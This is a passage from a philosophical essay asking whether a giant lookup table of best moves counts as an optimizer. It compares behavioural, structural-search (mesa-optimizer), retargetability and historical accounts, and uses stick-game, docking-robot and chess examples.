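Yudkowsky's measure starts from an outcome, while Flint's definition concerns how a system gets there. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom even after a push. Builders with materials and a plan also qualify, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

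Flint applies the definition to whole physical systems. A table on a disk is not an optimizing system, and Flint says the same of a neural network that only identifies faces in pictures. But the stick table, a pile and an opponent together form an optimizing system. If the table program moves first from a pile that is not a multiple of four, it takes the last stick however the opponent's moves disturb the game.

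Other disturbances can be tried with a robot. Suppose the robot has to reach a charging dock in the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. Its table has a row for each of the other 24 squares. The move is up in the rightmost column and right everywhere else. If someone picks the robot up halfway and puts it down on any square, it will reach the dock from there.

Now someone leaves a heavy crate on the floor. The table's only input is the robot's position, so if the crate is in its path, the robot pushes against it forever. A planning program with an out-of-date map would do the same. If the robot can see which squares are blocked, its table can cover crates too. There are 24 positions for the robot, and each of the remaining 23 squares is either free or blocked, which makes

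$$24 \times 2^{23} = 201{,}326{,}592$$

rows. If they are all correct, the robot gets round every arrangement of crates that a planner could get round.

A change to the table itself, however, can stop the robot from reaching the dock. If we change the small table's move for the square just below the dock from "up" to "left", the robot steps left from that square, then right again, and repeats this forever. All 20 squares in the lower four rows lead into this loop, so the robot now reaches the dock only from the four starting squares in the top row. It has no mechanism for detecting or correcting the error.

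A searcher generally does no better than the table when its code is disturbed. Flint describes a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting an estimate in the direction that reduces the error. If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, later steps correct it. But if someone changes the 2 in the formula for the slope to a 3, the program settles on the square root of three. Flint also notes that flipping one sign in a robot's code could make it push a ball to the highest point in a valley instead of the lowest, and that many other tiny changes would stop it altogether. The searcher can recover from damage to its working memory, which the table doesn't have, but it can't repair its goal or its method.

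Damage can also spread further in a planner than in the table with 201 million rows. One bad row in the table affects only journeys through one square with one arrangement of crates, but a planner uses the same few lines of code for every journey, so one bad line can ruin them all. Either system could repair itself, and this ability has little to do with searching. A table could keep three copies of each row and rewrite any copy that differs from the other two.

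Changing the goal does separate the planner from the table. If the dock moves to the bottom left corner, the planner needs a new pair of coordinates, but every row of the small table is wrong, because going right or up never brings the robot closer. Flint uses the ease of giving a system a new goal, which he calls retargetability, to grade optimizing systems, but does not require it. A ball in a valley has almost none. A tree has a little, since making it grow leaves of another shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once, and the table is most like the tree. A strict behaviourist cannot use this result, because rewriting rows or coordinates means changing the robot's internals, so the result depends on more than how the robot responds to its inputs.

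A critical review in the comments under Flint's essay argues that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer thinks an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A big enough table can also do this, because a policy assigns an action to every history of inputs. Suppose the robot can't see the crates but can feel a bump. A table with a row for every sequence of moves and bumps could lead it round a crate it has hit and keep it from hitting the same crate again, so from the outside the robot would appear to learn.

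*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency that has a similar result. Under this causal definition, from Kenton and colleagues, an agent would change its policy if it became aware that its actions had different effects. The stick table fails this test if the players may suddenly take four sticks, because its rows stay the same. It can adapt if it is given 21 more rows for the new rule and an input that announces which rule is in force. The search program needs the announcement too. A giant table has a row for every announcement it could receive, so it passes if "aware" means only that the information has arrived. If "aware" means more than that, the definition also includes a condition about what happens inside the system.

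### Explaining by goals or by mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered behaviourally minded people another way to handle such cases. One can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and working out a good move. Dennett calls the last method the intentional stance. Stich (2011) explains in *Collected Papers, Volume 1* that this stance tends to be most useful when a system is too complex for the other two methods, and that Dennett calls anything it can be successfully applied to an intentional system. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* stresses that success means efficient prediction, so it doesn't matter whether the computer "really" has desires.

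By this standard a large table of best moves is an intentional system. A table for Connect Four would have trillions of rows, and from the design stance we can predict only that the program will read one of them. Someone who knows that the program "wants to win" can predict, without seeing any rows, that it won't make a move that gives up a winning position.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett wants more than convenience before crediting something with goals. An animal may look for food in many different ways. Describing them by their goal is useful because it groups them together, while a physiological account would probably find nothing common to them that other behaviour lacked. The table does surprisingly well by this standard. It would read rows the same way if someone had filled them at random, so its mechanism cannot explain what the good moves have in common, but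 the fact that they all win can. In the stick game, though, the remainder rule also picks out the good moves, without referring to winning.

Under a similar condition in Yudkowsky's essay, talk of goals should shorten the description of what a system does, and no description without goals should be shorter still. If a coin always lands heads, we can say that without saying it *wants* to. The lamp panel is a borderline case, because "it copies each lamp" is about as short as "it tries to make the switches match".

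Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by what it does in each situation, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the possible agents, and M_d is the same for the possible devices.

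"Agents and Devices" tests its method for telling agents from devices on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents' possible goals were the balloons. The devices were lookup tables with 24 rows, one for each combination of the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. It classified a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of about 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but was still classified as an agent because that balloon was so hard to reach.

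One might expect every table to come out as a device, since the devices in the experiment are tables. The docking robot shows why this is wrong. Let the possible devices be all the tables that give one of four moves for each of the 24 squares, and treat them as equally likely. There are 4²⁴ = 2⁴⁸ of them. Let the possible agents be planners with a dock on any of the 25 squares, which choose at random when two moves are equally good. With the dock in a corner, this happens on 16 squares. After an observer has seen the robot leave every square once, the odds in favour of an agent are

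$$\frac{M_g}{M_d} = \frac{1/(25 \times 2^{16})}{1/2^{48}} = \frac{2^{32}}{25} \approx 172 \text{ million}$$

to one. Yet the robot runs on one of the tables in the device class. The calculation finds the better explanation of what the robot does, and the goal is a better explanation than 24 unrelated rows.

The answer depends on what the observer counts as a simple mechanism. If the list of devices gave extra weight to short rules such as "go right until the last column, then up", most of the advantage would disappear. Orseau and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which devices can be any computer program and shorter programs are more likely. A program can contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that planner to the description, however long one watches. They suggest penalizing devices for computing time to limit this. An observer who has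 read the robot's table can also predict every move without mentioning a goal.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching. Its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it is easy to describe the network as wanting to win. This is a good reason to talk about such a system as an agent, but a weaker reason to think that some fact about the machine makes it one, since an observer who learns more can reclassify the same machine from agent to device.

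### Ben-Yami's reply to Block

A behaviourist doesn't have to call Block's conversation machine intelligent. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that it isn't, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, Block's example supports a form of behaviourism. Ben-Yami sides with Wittgenstein, who held that there could be chaos inside as far as psychology is concerned.

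It is hard to find the fault in the machine's behaviour. It can't be in the transcript, because one version of the machine gives the same replies for an hour as Aunt Bertha, who is intelligent. Unusual tactics by the judge won't expose it either, because the stored replies also cover silence and looping, as Block pointed out in an online comment under the name NedBlock (2010). The fault must therefore lie outside the hour of typed conversation.

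A judge might expose the machine by exhausting its replies, an objection Block had already tried to answer with longer tables. A more promising objection is that the machine cannot talk about what is going on around it, because its programmers wrote every reply beforehand. If a fire alarm goes off and the judge types "What's that noise?", the machine can give the right answer only by luck, whereas Aunt Bertha can hear the alarm. The machine's words have no connection with the things they are supposed to be about, and anyone could discover this without opening the machine.

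This is a good objection to a machine that only receives typed sentences, but it does not work against Block's robot, whose table has a response for every series of sensory inputs, including the sound of an alarm. Psychologism, as Block defines it, is about systems whose behaviour matches completely, so pointing to a difference shows only that a particular table does not match a person, and Block can ask for a better one. If Ben-Yami still denied that the robot was intelligent, the reason could no longer be its behaviour. The remark about chaos inside suggests that Ben-Yami would instead call the robot intelligent.

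The same choice arises for optimizers. The stick table's failure with 30 sticks is a fault in its behaviour, so a behaviourist can cite it as a reason not to call the table an optimizer. Once the table has a correct row for every pile that could come up, its play has no faults, and the behaviourist has to call it an optimizer.

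## The view that an optimizer must search internally

Anyone who doesn't want to call a complete table an optimizer can adopt a structural account, which classifies a system by its internal processing. AI safety researchers most often cite the version by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents.

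A route planner that compares several routes and picks the shortest meets this definition. So does a training algorithm, which searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the trained network also runs such a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. They don't think an ordinary image classifier is one. Training has optimized the classifier to make few errors, but an optimized system need not optimize anything itself.

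A table that stores one response to each input does not compare options when it runs, so it does not meet the definition of an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues themselves conclude that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for every input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer.

Reading a table can also be considered a search, since a simple program goes through the rows until one matches the input. But the program checks only whether each row matches, so it would search the same way if every row contained a losing move. A program can also skip this search by using the input as the memory address of the answer.

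### Reasons for looking inside

The usual example in favour of the definition is a bottle cap. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, credits the example largely to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. It is meant to counter definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Far more water stays in a bottle with a cap than in one without, so the cap would count as optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

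A defender of these definitions can reply that "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any description that gives it a goal. Filan therefore adds a more complicated example, the liver. If Filan's liver stopped working, Filan would die and stop earning money, and given how the rest of the body works, the liver could do little more to raise Filan's bank balance. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing a bank balance.

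In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that such definitions also leave out some real optimizers. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who imagined people doing something of their own accord while someone else stood ready to make them do it if they didn't. A similar case would be a program that plans a van's route while a dispatcher waits to send the same route if the program fails. The program searches for a route, even though the parcels would arrive just as soon without it.

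These examples are good evidence against the definitions Filan criticizes, but weaker evidence against counting tables as optimizers. A table responds to its input, while a bottle cap does the same thing in every situation. One reader of Filan's post suggested that an optimizer must sense the state of some system, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect the two so that its actions tend to raise some objective. As Filan wants, this rules out the cap, which senses nothing, and it rules out the liver as an optimizer of bank balances, because the liver senses blood but not bank accounts. A robot that runs on a table of good moves meets all the conditions.

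Filan also has a practical reason for looking inside a system. Programmers might unknowingly train a system that contains an optimizer, and they would want to find this out from the code before running it. A definition based on whether attributing goals to a system helps to predict its behavior doesn't suit this purpose, because someone who has the code no longer needs that help.

Evan Hubinger gave a related reason in a 2021 interview on AXRP, the podcast Filan hosts. Suppose a developer trains a model on small mazes with a green arrow marking the end of each, then puts it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that learned to look for the end and one that learned to look for green arrows would behave identically in training, but in the larger mazes the first would go to the end and the second to the arrow. A model that learned useful habits but no objective might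 get lost. According to Hubinger, which of these models the developer gets depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Those biases act on a model's internals, for example by favouring simple mechanisms, so estimating how likely training is to produce an optimizer requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

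This is a good reason to use the search definition for networks trained on limited data. It doesn't apply to a giant lookup table, which has a row for every maze and arrow position. The rows determine where the table will go. If someone filled them by copying an arrow-seeking planner, the table will go to the arrow as reliably as the planner, and do the same damage if going there is harmful.

Finding the objective inside a system can also be difficult. Filan asked Hubinger about a bad programmer whose maze program has a variable called "my_utility", which stands for the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which actually minimizes it, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the variable's value. A represented objective is therefore the standard a system actually uses to compare options, and reading the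 labels in the code is not enough to identify it.

### A world model and a search process

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth looks for a world model as well as a search process. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* concerns a conjecture that any system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains both. For Wentworth, showing that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts does not count.

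Wentworth identifies each part by its inputs and outputs. The world model takes in observations and answers queries. The search process takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that scores well on it. Nothing else passes between the search process and the rest of the system, apart from random noise. A robot's world model, for instance, might hold a map of the room, and its search process might receive the location of a charging dock and return a route.

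A search process can work without listing whole plans and comparing them. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores nearby but few gaps in the calendar, so the person first looks for a free time and then picks a store close to wherever they will be. They also need to go straight home with the frozen food, which favours the end of the day. Each of these steps rules out many plans that the person never considers one by one. A commenter asked whether some enumeration isn't still necessary, since a computer has to go through a database to display the open stores. Wentworth replied that enumeration works well once the problem is small, and that most of the work goes into breaking a large problem into small ones.

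Hubinger's and Wentworth's definitions overlap but aren't the same. A chess program that can only plan for checkmate satisfies Hubinger's because it compares candidates by an objective, but it may not accept a broad enough range of goals to satisfy Wentworth's. Other programs accept many problems without comparing candidates. Suppose the task is to find the number whose squared distances from 3, 5 and 10 have the smallest sum. One program tries the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and finds a total of 29 for 5, 26 for 6 and 29 for 7, so it answers 6. Another adds the three numbers, divides by three and gets 6 without comparing it with any other number.

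Oliver Sourbut made this objection in a comment, using the example of matrix inversion, which solves larger problems of the same kind. Sourbut regards matrix inversion as a powerful heuristic and would reserve the word "search" for processes that weigh proposals, but Wentworth's description seems to cover it unless the phrase "fairly broad range" excludes it. The program that takes the average isn't a lookup table either, since it works for any three numbers. A system can therefore fail the search definition without otherwise resembling a lookup table.

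Another commenter questioned whether modelling and planning have to be separate. An agent could start with a rough plan and improve it in small steps. At each step it would sample several possible models of the world and adjust the plan to suit them, giving more weight to the models that fit its observations. It would end up with the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is probably like and then plans, but its memory would never contain a model of what it believes overall. The commenter expected this approach to need more computation, and thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient agents keep modelling and planning separate.

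### Giving the system a new goal

If a system has a separate search process, someone could give that process a different goal without changing anything else. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes making AI systems safe this way. Researchers would find the search process inside a trained system, find the system's own concept of what people want, and rewire the search to aim at it. This also suggests a test for telling a searcher from a table, since a change of goal separated the docking robot's planner from its table.

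The table can pass this test if the goal is one of its inputs. On the five-by-five grid without crates, the dock can be on any of 25 squares, and so can the robot. A table with a row for each combination has 25 × 25 = 625 rows, including 25 that tell the robot to stay where it is. Moving the dock now means changing one input. In general, a table that covers G goals and H histories has

$$G \times H$$

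rows, because each goal requires a complete policy of its own.

G can become enormous even in a small room. Suppose the owner may mark any set of squares as acceptable places to stop. There are 2²⁵ − 1 = 33,554,431 nonempty sets, and with 25 possible positions for the robot, the table needs 838,860,775 rows. A planner needs a list of 25 ticks or blanks and the same few lines of code as before.

Apart from its size, this table fits Wentworth's description of a search process if each row contains a whole route, because it takes in a goal, returns a good plan and exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system. Wentworth does not accept behavioural equivalence as enough for the system as a whole, but identifies the search process inside it by how it behaves towards the rest of the system. To exclude the table, Wentworth would have to limit its size or add a condition on how the plan is produced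 from the goal. Hubinger's definition includes such a condition, since it requires a search through candidates.

Retargeting therefore measures different things depending on how it is done. A tester who only changes the goal input learns which goals the system can handle. Neither the planner nor the table can handle all of them. For example, a planner that accepts only coordinates can't take the instruction to stay away from the window. A tester who opens the machine can also learn how much must be added to support a new kind of goal. The planner may need a few more lines, while the table needs H new rows for every goal added. This second result measures how much the system has compressed its policies, not whether it searches. The remainder rule for the stick game is as compressed as a program could be and contains no table, but it can't accept a new goal either.

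Some searchers would be hard to retarget as well. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal pointed to Stockfish, a strong chess program that speeds up its search with knowledge about which moves tend to win. If someone gave it a goal about the number of its pawns, that knowledge would no longer help, and its endgame tables would be useless. Wentworth had already answered a similar worry with a general method for producing such shortcuts. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to estimate how far there is to go. This estimate works for any start and destination, so it doesn't depend on a particular goal. The commenter still expected that finding equally good shortcuts for pawns would take a separate learning process. That seems right for chess, and it means a searcher becomes harder to retarget the more it relies on stored knowledge about one goal.

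### Searching a few moves and looking up the rest

A chess program might look four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and read a stored evaluation of each position it reaches. If every position allows 30 moves, the program reads 30⁴ = 810,000 evaluations. It then works backwards, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's, to find the best of its 30 immediate moves.

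A programmer could do part of this work beforehand. If the stored values already include one move of looking ahead, the program only has to search three moves and read 27,000 values. If they include two moves, it reads 900, and if they include three, it reads 30. The programmer could also store the chosen move for each position, so that the program reads one row and plays that move. All five programs make the same move in every position, as long as they break ties the same way.

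Under Hubinger's definition, the program that compares 30 stored values is an optimizer, but the program that reads a stored move is not. Yet the comparison takes almost no time, and nearly all the computation for both programs was done before the game began. Böck's Connect Four table, a real example, stores outcomes for a program to compare, and one more pass through the positions could replace those outcomes with moves. It would be strange if this last pass stopped the program from being an optimizer when storing trillions of results had not.

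People are hybrids too. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked whether someone who jumps at a loud noise, or does what the calendar says, is an optimizer. Hubinger answered that searching before every movement would take far too much effort, but that people clearly search at least some of the time, and may use search to choose the habits they then follow. Hubinger counts them as mesa-optimizers, though not as a central example. Similarly, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* cites cognitive science research finding that people respond almost entirely from habit when a task is familiar or they have too much else to think about, and can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

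If searching some of the time is enough, a giant table can become an optimizer just by adding a planner that runs only when a row is missing. If no row is ever missing, the planner never runs, and every response comes from storage. The definition gives a clearer answer when applied to a single decision than to the whole machine. A person who plans a holiday and then drives home by habit searched while planning but not while driving.

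One might also treat search as a matter of degree. In the chess example, the programs do between zero and four moves' worth of searching when they run, and one need not pick a point in that range where optimization begins. The degree is harder to measure in less tidy systems. *Searching for Search*, another essay from Conjecture, measures optimization in bits, much as Yudkowsky does, and considers where the bits come from. Comparing candidates is only one source. Chess masters remember positions from real games well because they treat groups of pieces as single units, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Concepts like these rule out most possible arrangements before any candidates are compared. But search must involve more than narrowing down possibilities, since an image classifier also goes from a vast number of possible pictures to one label, and the essay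 notes that this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about.

### Computing by repeated lookup

The theory of computation raises a different difficulty. A Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that Turing described in 1936, has a tape of symbols and a control unit that is always in one of a finite number of states. The control unit is itself a small table that lists, for each state and each symbol under the reading head, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

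For example, three rows are enough to add one to a binary number of any length. The machine starts at the last digit. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and stops. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves one place to the left, where it consults the table again. If it reads a blank, it has run out of digits, so it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

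A Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough tape and time. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape, and one of these has a table of only 22 rows. A program that searches for chess moves could run on this machine, and at every step the machine would only look up a row. So if looking up rows in a table ruled out searching, no computer could search.

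Proponents of this view can distinguish two kinds of table. Each row of a response table contains a finished answer, so the machine reads only one row per answer. Each row of a transition table contains the next step of a computation, so the machine has to read many rows in turn and keep its intermediate results on the tape. When a Turing machine runs a chess search, it writes candidate moves and their scores on the tape, and later steps depend on them. Changing a score halfway through might therefore change the move it chooses. A response table could also print candidates and scores beside its answer, but changing a printed score would not affect the move, because the move is already stored in the row.

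This answers the objection because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs. A Turing machine can run a search even though each of its steps is a lookup, whereas the response table runs no search. The three rows for adding one also show that the whole machine runs the algorithm, not the table alone, because without the tape the rows are only a list of three responses.

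There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of table, however. Take binary numbers of exactly twenty digits, and let a number made up entirely of ones roll over to zeros, as on a car's odometer. The machine then needs no row for a blank. It could also read several digits at once, which takes more rows and fewer steps:

| Digits read at once | Rows in the table | Most lookups needed |
|---|---|---|
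| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

The table for single digits is a transition table, the table for all twenty digits is a response table, and the others fall in between. A programmer could shorten a chess search in the same way, by storing the results of longer and longer stretches of the computation. The search would disappear gradually, as it did in McDermott's conversion of a program into if-statements. The distinction is still clear for a giant lookup table, which is at the far end of this range, with one lookup per response.

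### Optimizing without searching

Even if the definition describes search correctly, some optimizers may not search. Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two things. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each before it settles on one. A controller gets a single run at its task, and every action affects what it can do next. Demski's standard example of a controller is a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a formula, without comparing any plans. By Hubinger's definition, such a missile would have no goal, and neither would a plant, which Demski compares to a very complex thermostat. A chess program is a controller in the game it is playing, and uses selection to choose its moves.

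Demski says only that one should study both sides of the line Hubinger and colleagues drew, not that they drew it in the wrong place. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that their real worry is a system that pushes the world in some coherent and unsafe direction, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. *Malign generalization without internal search* argues that it isn't necessary. An agent could learn a separate heuristic for each kind of situation and pick among them with a list of cases. A simulated spacecraft that had only ever landed on red pads might skilfully apply the wrong heuristic when red meant something else. Ivan Vendrov makes a similar reservation in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Vendrov argues that training does little to favour search, which uses computation that could go into running a better policy,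 but grants that training might still produce controllers.

Evolution is also a difficult case for this definition. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an optimizer that produced human brains, and it does generate many candidates and keep some of them. But nothing in nature represents reproductive fitness and scores organisms against it, so evolution seems to fail the condition that an optimizer explicitly represent its objective. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* discusses the same definition in arguing that people should be more careful about using evolution as an analogy for AI development.

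Filan still thinks that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but wrote in a later review of the bottle cap post that he knew of no mechanical definition of optimization that handles the post's counterexamples. Counting controllers as optimizers would solve part of the problem. The bottle cap has no sensors and can do only one thing, so Demski expects that it could score very low on a measure of "control power" and a thermostat could score high. A robot that runs on a complete lookup table would also score high, because, according to Demski, a system's internal workings don't affect whether it is a controller. Anyone who calls the missile an optimizer because it steers well, but says the table-driven robot isn't one, needs a reason other than the absence of search.

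## The view that the optimization lies in the table's past

Under both the behavioural and structural accounts, whether a table counts as an optimizer depends on the table as it is now. But the stick table wins only because some process worked out winning moves and wrote them down, and one might think this history determines whether it counts. People have drawn two conclusions from that idea.

On the historical account, the finished table is an optimizer because somebody made it to win, which makes winning its function, just as pumping blood is the function of a heart. On the causal-origin account, the table is not an optimizer, because the optimization took place in the process that filled it and the table only stores the result.

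Suppose the search program filled the 21 rows on Monday, and somebody then deleted the program. On Tuesday the table beats a visitor. On the historical account, the visitor lost to an optimizer, whereas the causal-origin account attributes the loss to Monday's optimization and holds that nothing was optimizing on Tuesday. Supporters of both accounts agree that nobody can classify the table just by examining it, because two tables with the same rows can have different histories.

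### What a table is for

The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan defends a theory of functions that suits the historical account. According to *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989), a thing can get a function in roughly two ways. The first is that it is a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and exists because they did that job, as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. The second is that it comes from a device that has a certain job and normally does that job by producing things of this kind. Millikan calls functions of the second kind "derived".

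The stick table has a derived function if a programmer wrote the search program to win games and the program does so by filling tables. If people later copy the table because it wins, the copies also have a function in the way hearts do.

This theory explains how something can have a function and fail to perform it. A can opener that won't open cans is still a can opener, and a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Suppose a copying error changes the stick table's move for seven sticks from 3 to 2. The table now leaves five sticks, and a competent opponent takes one and wins. The altered row is a mistake because, given its history, the table is supposed to win. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power needs an ordering of outcomes from worst to best as an input, and a table's history can provide one.

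However, having a function is not enough to make something an optimizer. On Millikan's theory, screwdrivers and kidneys have functions, and Filan's bottle cap would too. A defender of the historical account has to say which functions matter. Perhaps the relevant function is giving a good response to each of many different inputs, which the table has and the cap lacks. But that would bring the historical account close to the behavioural one, with "is supposed to give good responses" in place of "gives good responses".

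### Tracing improbability to its source

The causal-origin account resembles an argument in Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), an essay about consciousness. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but isn't conscious. A body with a giant lookup table in place of its brain seems to be one, since it would write papers about consciousness even though the table only retrieves stored outputs. Yudkowsky asks where those papers come from.

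The method is based on a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father. They asked what made a wind-up toy go, and traced its motion to the spring, the boy who wound it, the food he had eaten and finally the sun. Yudkowsky traces improbability in the same way. Very few possible tables would give the replies a given person would give, so if someone has such a table, something must account for it. Yudkowsky grants that philosophers don't normally have to explain how the things in their thought experiments came about, but argues that this table's origin matters.

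The obvious way to get the table is to take a complete description of a human brain, compute its response to every possible series of inputs and store the results. The table then writes about consciousness because a conscious process produced what it writes. Yudkowsky compares it to a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a person at the other end of the line. (Filling the table would also create vast numbers of people, most of them driven mad by inputs that made no sense.)

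An imaginary philosopher replies that a random process generated the table, and that it matches a human being by chance. Yudkowsky answers that this is like drawing the right string from a bin that holds every possible string of zeros and ones of the same length. If some procedure selected a humanlike table by design, then that procedure explains the match and is probably conscious itself. The table is still like a cellphone, but with one more step between it and a person.

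The philosopher then insists that someone drew the right table by pure chance. Yudkowsky replies that the improbability then comes from the philosopher, a conscious person who has singled out this table from all the others and asked people to imagine it.

The philosopher's choice of this table explains only why people are discussing it rather than one full of gibberish. Within the thought experiment, the table exists by luck, no matter who describes it.

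The demand for an explanation carries over to optimization, and in the stick game it can be made exact. If each row stores its move in two bits, the 21 rows take up 42 bits, and there are 2⁴² possible tables, or about 4.4 trillion. In five of the rows, those for multiples of four, every move loses against good play, so any of the three legal moves will do. That leaves 3⁵ = 243 tables that play as well as possible, and the improbability to be explained is

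$$-\log_2 \frac{243}{2^{42}} \approx 34 \text{ bits}$$

or about one chance in 18 billion. The other eight bits record only which losing move to make. The search program accounts for the 34 bits, since it filled each row by checking which moves leave the opponent unable to force a win.

Similarly, Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects an arbitrarily generated AI to behave morally needs to explain how someone chose its design from the huge number of possible designs, because such specific behaviour is unlikely to arise by chance. This argument doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious.

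The other half of the essay applies less well to tables. Yudkowsky concludes that tracing talk about consciousness back far enough will generally lead to consciousness. The corresponding claim would be that tracing a good table back will lead to a search. But someone can fill the stick table using the remainder rule, by dividing 21 numbers by four, without comparing any moves. To find a search, one has to go back further, to whoever discovered the rule, and one could continue to the evolution of that person's brain. The sun is also a cause of the toy's motion, but it didn't wind the toy up, so the causal-origin account needs a place to stop. A reasonable choice is the nearest process that compared alternatives by the standard in question, which for a trained network would be its training.

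### Garrabrant's conjecture

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. *Agent structure problem*, a short guide to the topic, calls the general idea a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove.

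A giant lookup table that behaves like an agent is not an immediate counterexample to the conjecture, because the only way to get one may be to have an agent-like system look for it. A program that prints every possible table is not one either, because someone would still have to point out the right table. Garrabrant compares the conjecture to the idea that correlation does imply causation. If two clocks always agree, neither has to control the other, but something must explain the agreement, such as a radio signal that sets both.

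Wentworth's conjecture about agent-like structure is bolder because it places the world model and the search process inside the system itself. Neither version has been proved. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* calls the question heavily under-specified and reports that the project behind it was too short to find and prove a theorem.

The conjecture depends on what "agent-like" means. Garrabrant suggests that an agent-like architecture might have a goal and a model of the world, and search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Agent-like behaviour is harder to define. If it means behaviour that only such an architecture can produce, the conjecture is true by definition and uninteresting.

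The conjecture can also become trivial if "search" and "world model" are defined too broadly. A Sphex wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way, resembles a small lookup table that evolution filled. If the wasp's behaviour is agent-like, the conjecture requires evolution to have an agent-like architecture. One could call the surroundings of the wasp's ancestors the world model, and their births and deaths the search, but then nearly any process that reliably produces a particular result would qualify. Evolution seems not to meet the stricter definition from Hubinger and colleagues, because it doesn't represent its objective, so under that definition the wasp may be a counterexample. The conjecture is interesting only if some definition lies between these extremes, and nobody has found one that leads to a proof.

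### If the rules had been different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more precise, causal definition of agency, in which an agent is something that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

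Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

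and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now an experimenter lowers q to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. The two chances swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left. Lowering p to 0.25 instead would have the same effect.

A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

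The corresponding experiment in the stick game is to let the players take up to four sticks. The finished table fails, as before, because its moves stay the same, while the best table for the new game has different moves in 14 of its 21 rows. This count again uses one stick as the move for lost piles. But if the search program is given the new rule before it fills the table, it writes those 14 moves, so the table and the program together pass the test.

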